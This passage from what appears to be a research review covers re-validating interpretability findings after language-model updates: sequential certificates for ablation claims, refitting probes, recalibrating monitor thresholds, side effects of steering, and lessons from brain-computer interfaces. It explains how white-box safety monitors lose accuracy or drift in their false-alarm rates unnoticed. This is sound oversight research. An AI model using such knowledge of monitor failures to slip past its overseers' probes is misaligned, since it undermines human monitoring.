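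Results from real models can be clear in one comparison and unclear in the other. For example, the old carriers that Wilam removed from the finished OpenCoder were clearly weaker than the current ones but not clearly stronger than random neurons (p = 0.09).

The random sets should come from the same layers as the old set. Four of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers, so random heads from the whole model would have been a less closely matched comparison. For a model this small, such controls take very little compute. Huang's whole analysis, with all 144 heads and 1,000 random draws of each kind, took a little over three minutes on an Apple M5 processor. This was partly because Huang ablated heads one at a time, so the effect of a random set was an average of numbers already computed. If the claim is about ablating several heads together, each random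 set needs its own run, because heads can compensate for one another.

### How many trials a claim needs

Someone who re-checks many findings has to decide how many prompts to test for each. *The price of knowing how a network computes* gives a way to calculate this for claims with a threshold, such as "swapping these heads changes the answer for more than 90% of prompt pairs". Its certificates are tests that a researcher may stop after any trial. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it is at most α, however long the test runs. With an ordinary significance test, a researcher who checks the result after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

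A simple certificate works like a series of bets. The score starts at 1. After each trial, the researcher multiplies it by the probability of the outcome if the true success rate were 95%, divided by its probability if the rate were 90%:

after a success: score × 0.95/0.90 ≈ score × 1.056

after a failure: score × 0.05/0.10 = score × 0.5

She asserts the claim once the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair, and a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. At lower true rates, that chance is even smaller.

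If the true rate p is above 90%, a well-chosen bet makes the score grow. The logarithm of the score can rise by at most D per trial on average, where D is the information distance from the network to the nearest case in which the claim would be false. Here that case is a success rate of exactly 90%, so

D = p ln(p/0.90) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.10)

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

No certificate that is sure to establish the claim eventually can need fewer trials on average. For α = 0.05, the minimum depends strongly on how far the true rate is above the threshold:

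| True success rate | D | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | about 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |

Reducing the gap from five points to one increases the data required for the test by a factor of 29. In practice the researcher doesn't know the true rate, so she has to spread her bets over many possible rates, which requires more data. In simulated audits of the ten Pythia-160m runs, the median amount of data required was 2.3 times the minimum.

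If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when the true rate is exactly at the threshold, or when the experiment cannot detect the relevant difference. For the second reason, measuring the new model's accuracy cannot replace intervening on its components.

To establish that an old set has stopped working, the researcher has to run a second test, for the claim that its success rate is below 90%. Failing to certify the set is not evidence of this. Large changes can be established in few trials, with a minimum of about three if a head's rate has fallen to 29%. If neither test has succeeded when the budget runs out, the finding is undecided.

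### Audits of real models

The researchers also tried their certificates on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the sets of heads to test and the resources they expected the audit to use. They then drew a new pair of prompts for every intervention.

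They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set also passed the threshold on a separate sample of prompts. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certificates, so a small pilot is usually enough to estimate how many will be needed. One of the exceptions was a claim about multiple-choice questions in a Qwen2.5 model, which took 11,794 interventions instead of the predicted 3,053. They also certified a claim about a safety mechanism, which shows that the method is not limited to attention heads.

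Estimating the success rate from a small sample is much less reliable than using the certificates. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. Chance alone can produce such errors, since a set that works on 89.5% of all prompts has a better than one in three chance of working on at least 91 out of 100. The certificates led to no such false claim in 3,600 simulated audits.

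A certificate applies only to the weights and the kind of prompts that the researcher tested. The 5% limit applies to each claim separately, so someone who re-checks 100 findings that have all fallen just below their thresholds could still expect up to five false certificates.

Testing a known set takes far fewer interventions than searching for a new one. All 220 certificates together took about 340,000 interventions, while finding and ranking the candidate sets took about 8 million, although these reused stored activations. Proving that no smaller set is enough can also take many interventions. Ruling out single heads took about 1,000 per model, but ruling out pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. It therefore makes sense to test the old set first, since a certificate is enough to show whether it still works. A new search is necessary if the old set fails, or if the claim is that it matters more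 than any other set.

### Refitting a probe

If an old probe fails, the obvious repair is to train a new one on labelled examples. Duan also tested a cheaper method that needs no labels. He ran the old and new models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activations:

score = old probe(A × new activations)

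Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, update, layer and monitoring task. In 105 of them, the old probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. The map repaired the other 111 by a lenient standard, which counted a probe as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 70%. Many results were much better than that. For example, probes for personal information had lost 13 to 15 points, and the map brought them back to about 85% to 86%, compared with 85.5% before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two models' activations.

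A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim fitted similar maps and left the threshold unchanged. The probes still ranked prompts well, but the false alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with maps fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with maps restricted to rotations. Recalibrating the threshold therefore has to be the last step, after any change to the direction.

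The harmless prompts used to reset the threshold can also give early warning that the false alarm rate has changed. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from these prompts' scores and detected 92% of the cases in which it had at least doubled or halved, compared with only 2% for a check based on AUROC.

### Refitting an intervention and checking its side effects

Steering vectors need a broader test because they change what the model does. Ravulapalli and Chadha used steering to correct mistakes about which task a prompt had assigned to each name. When a probe disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the activations towards the probe's answer, always with the same relative strength.

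| Model and training step | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 32.3% | 75.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 8,000 | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 32.1% | 59.7% |

At step 8,000, steering repaired 56 of the smaller model's 298 wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell, so steering must have made more than 56 correct answers wrong. Testing only the mistakes would have missed this harm. Held-out tests should therefore include prompts the model already answers correctly and, ideally, unrelated tasks.

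A different strength might not have helped at step 8,000. At the same strength, pushing towards the true answer, which the researchers knew, repaired 239 of the 298 mistakes. The intervention could evidently change the model's answers, so much of the problem was probably that the probe chose the wrong target. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not fully separate the two explanations because their saved files contained only totals, which is a good reason to record the result for each prompt. They also chose a new layer at each checkpoint, so the table does not isolate the effect of further training on a fixed intervention.

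Some developers write a steering direction permanently into the weights instead of adding it while the model runs. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of such an edit, even when much of the original behaviour came back. An intact edit in the new weights is therefore not evidence that the steering still works. A vector added at run time is easier to maintain because a developer can replace it with one computed from the new model. The experiments updated all the weights, which the paper describes as the worst case for steering, so the original behaviour may return less often after lighter fine-tuning.

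### When to check again

During pretraining, the interval between checks should match the model's rate of change. Suppose a researcher can tolerate 20% turnover beyond the noise floor. In Wilam's measurements of OpenCoder, the carriers of a typical construct changed by 19% over 1,000 steps just before 84 billion tokens, so she would have needed to check about every 1,000 steps at that stage. Near the end of pretraining, they changed by 30% over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, so the interval could have been longer, but still under 20,000 steps.

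High turnover can also make checks seem more necessary than they are, because an old set may keep working after many of its members have left the list. If the share kept is close to 100% in several checks in a row, the researcher can reasonably wait longer before the next one. Fine-tuning, a new data mix or a sudden jump in the loss should prompt an immediate check.

A developer with hundreds of probes may not be able to re-check them all after every update. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would lose the most accuracy, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and how well each probe separated the classes. If developers could re-check only 30% of the probes, using this model's ranking would have found as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods.

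The predictions also worked for types of update that were not in the training data. Their rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model that was not in the training data, the advantage was much smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64). Duan studied only two language models, so developers should use such a ranking to decide which probes to test first, but should still test them all.

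### A precedent in brain-computer interfaces

People who build brain-computer interfaces have faced this maintenance problem for years. Electrodes in a paralysed person's brain record activity, and a decoder translates it into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The decoder gradually loses accuracy as the electrodes shift, cells die and neurons change their responses. The user may have to stop once or several times a day and attempt prescribed movements to recalibrate it.

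One remedy relies on shared patterns in neural activity. The activity of many neurons tends to follow a small number of these patterns, which can stay stable even if the electrodes pick up different neurons. Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, on a monkey that controlled a cursor by pressing with its wrist. On one day, they trained a recurrent network to model how the shared patterns change over time, and a decoder to read the wrist force from them. On another day, they kept the core of the network and the decoder fixed and retrained only the parts that connect the recordings to the network, until its internal states had a similar distribution to those of the first day. This retraining used no information about what the monkey was doing.

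The recordings covered 20 sessions over 95 days, which gave 380 combinations of a training day and a different test day. The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variation in the force that the decoder predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if the decoder does worse than always predicting the average. An unadjusted decoder had a negative R² in 223 of the 380 combinations. With alignment, R² was never negative, and the median was 0.91, close to the 0.97 that the decoder achieved on the day of its training. On a reaching task with another set of recordings, the median was 0.78. All these tests used recorded data, so the monkeys were not controlling anything with the aligned decoders.

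In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) found that alignment also considerably improved decoding between distant days in two people they recorded for two to three years. But their method needed the complete recordings from both days, so it could not run during everyday use.

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about alignment in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. They analysed 73 sessions from one person over five years, and every unsupervised method they tried failed when the two sessions were far enough apart. In simulations, when one alignment method was used to make repeated small corrections, its errors built up until it stopped working. A method that guessed which target the user was aiming for, and retrained the decoder on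 these guesses, avoided this problem. It kept a participant's cursor working for a month without supervised recalibration.

The comparison suggests that language model developers should not rely on a long chain of label-free alignments, and they seldom need to. Unlike researchers who study brains, which cannot be returned to last month's state, developers can run the old and new weights on the same prompts. Each new activation then has a known counterpart, which makes alignment easier, and developers can align every new checkpoint directly with a well-tested original. They also still have the labelled prompts, so they can retrain a probe without guessing the labels.

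### Refitting or choosing a more durable target

Researchers can also refit less often by choosing a target that changes less. A probe on a whole layer is usually better for monitoring than a list of neurons. A decoder trained on several checkpoints may also last longer than one trained on a single checkpoint, as decoders trained on several days of recordings did in mouse parietal cortex.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses probes that describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of anchor inputs. These similarities stay the same if an update only rotates the layer's activations. Shire and Kim report that the AUROC of these probes changed less after updates to Qwen2.5 models.

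Durable targets are often too general for an intervention. They can also fail unnoticed, because a developer whose probe has survived several updates may trust it too much after the next one. For edits and ablations, refitting is the only real option. For monitoring, a durable probe gives some protection between checks, but the developer still has to test it and reset its threshold after each update. Refitting a linear probe takes little work when labels exist, so durability matters most when labels are scarce or updates are very frequent.

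Findings on a released model don't need re-checking or recalibrating if its weights stay the same. A sound finding about those weights remains true, so repeating the test can only correct an error in the original measurement. For a quantised copy, a quick spot check should be enough, because quantisation seldom harms probes. None of the 840 probe tests that Duan ran on quantised models fell below an AUROC of 70%. A fine-tuned copy needs the full procedure.

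Even if a model hasn't changed, a monitor on it needs to be tested again on recent inputs when users start sending different kinds of prompts. A company may update a model's weights without changing its name, so outsiders who can only reach the model through the company's service cannot assume that an old finding still applies unless the company identifies the exact version.
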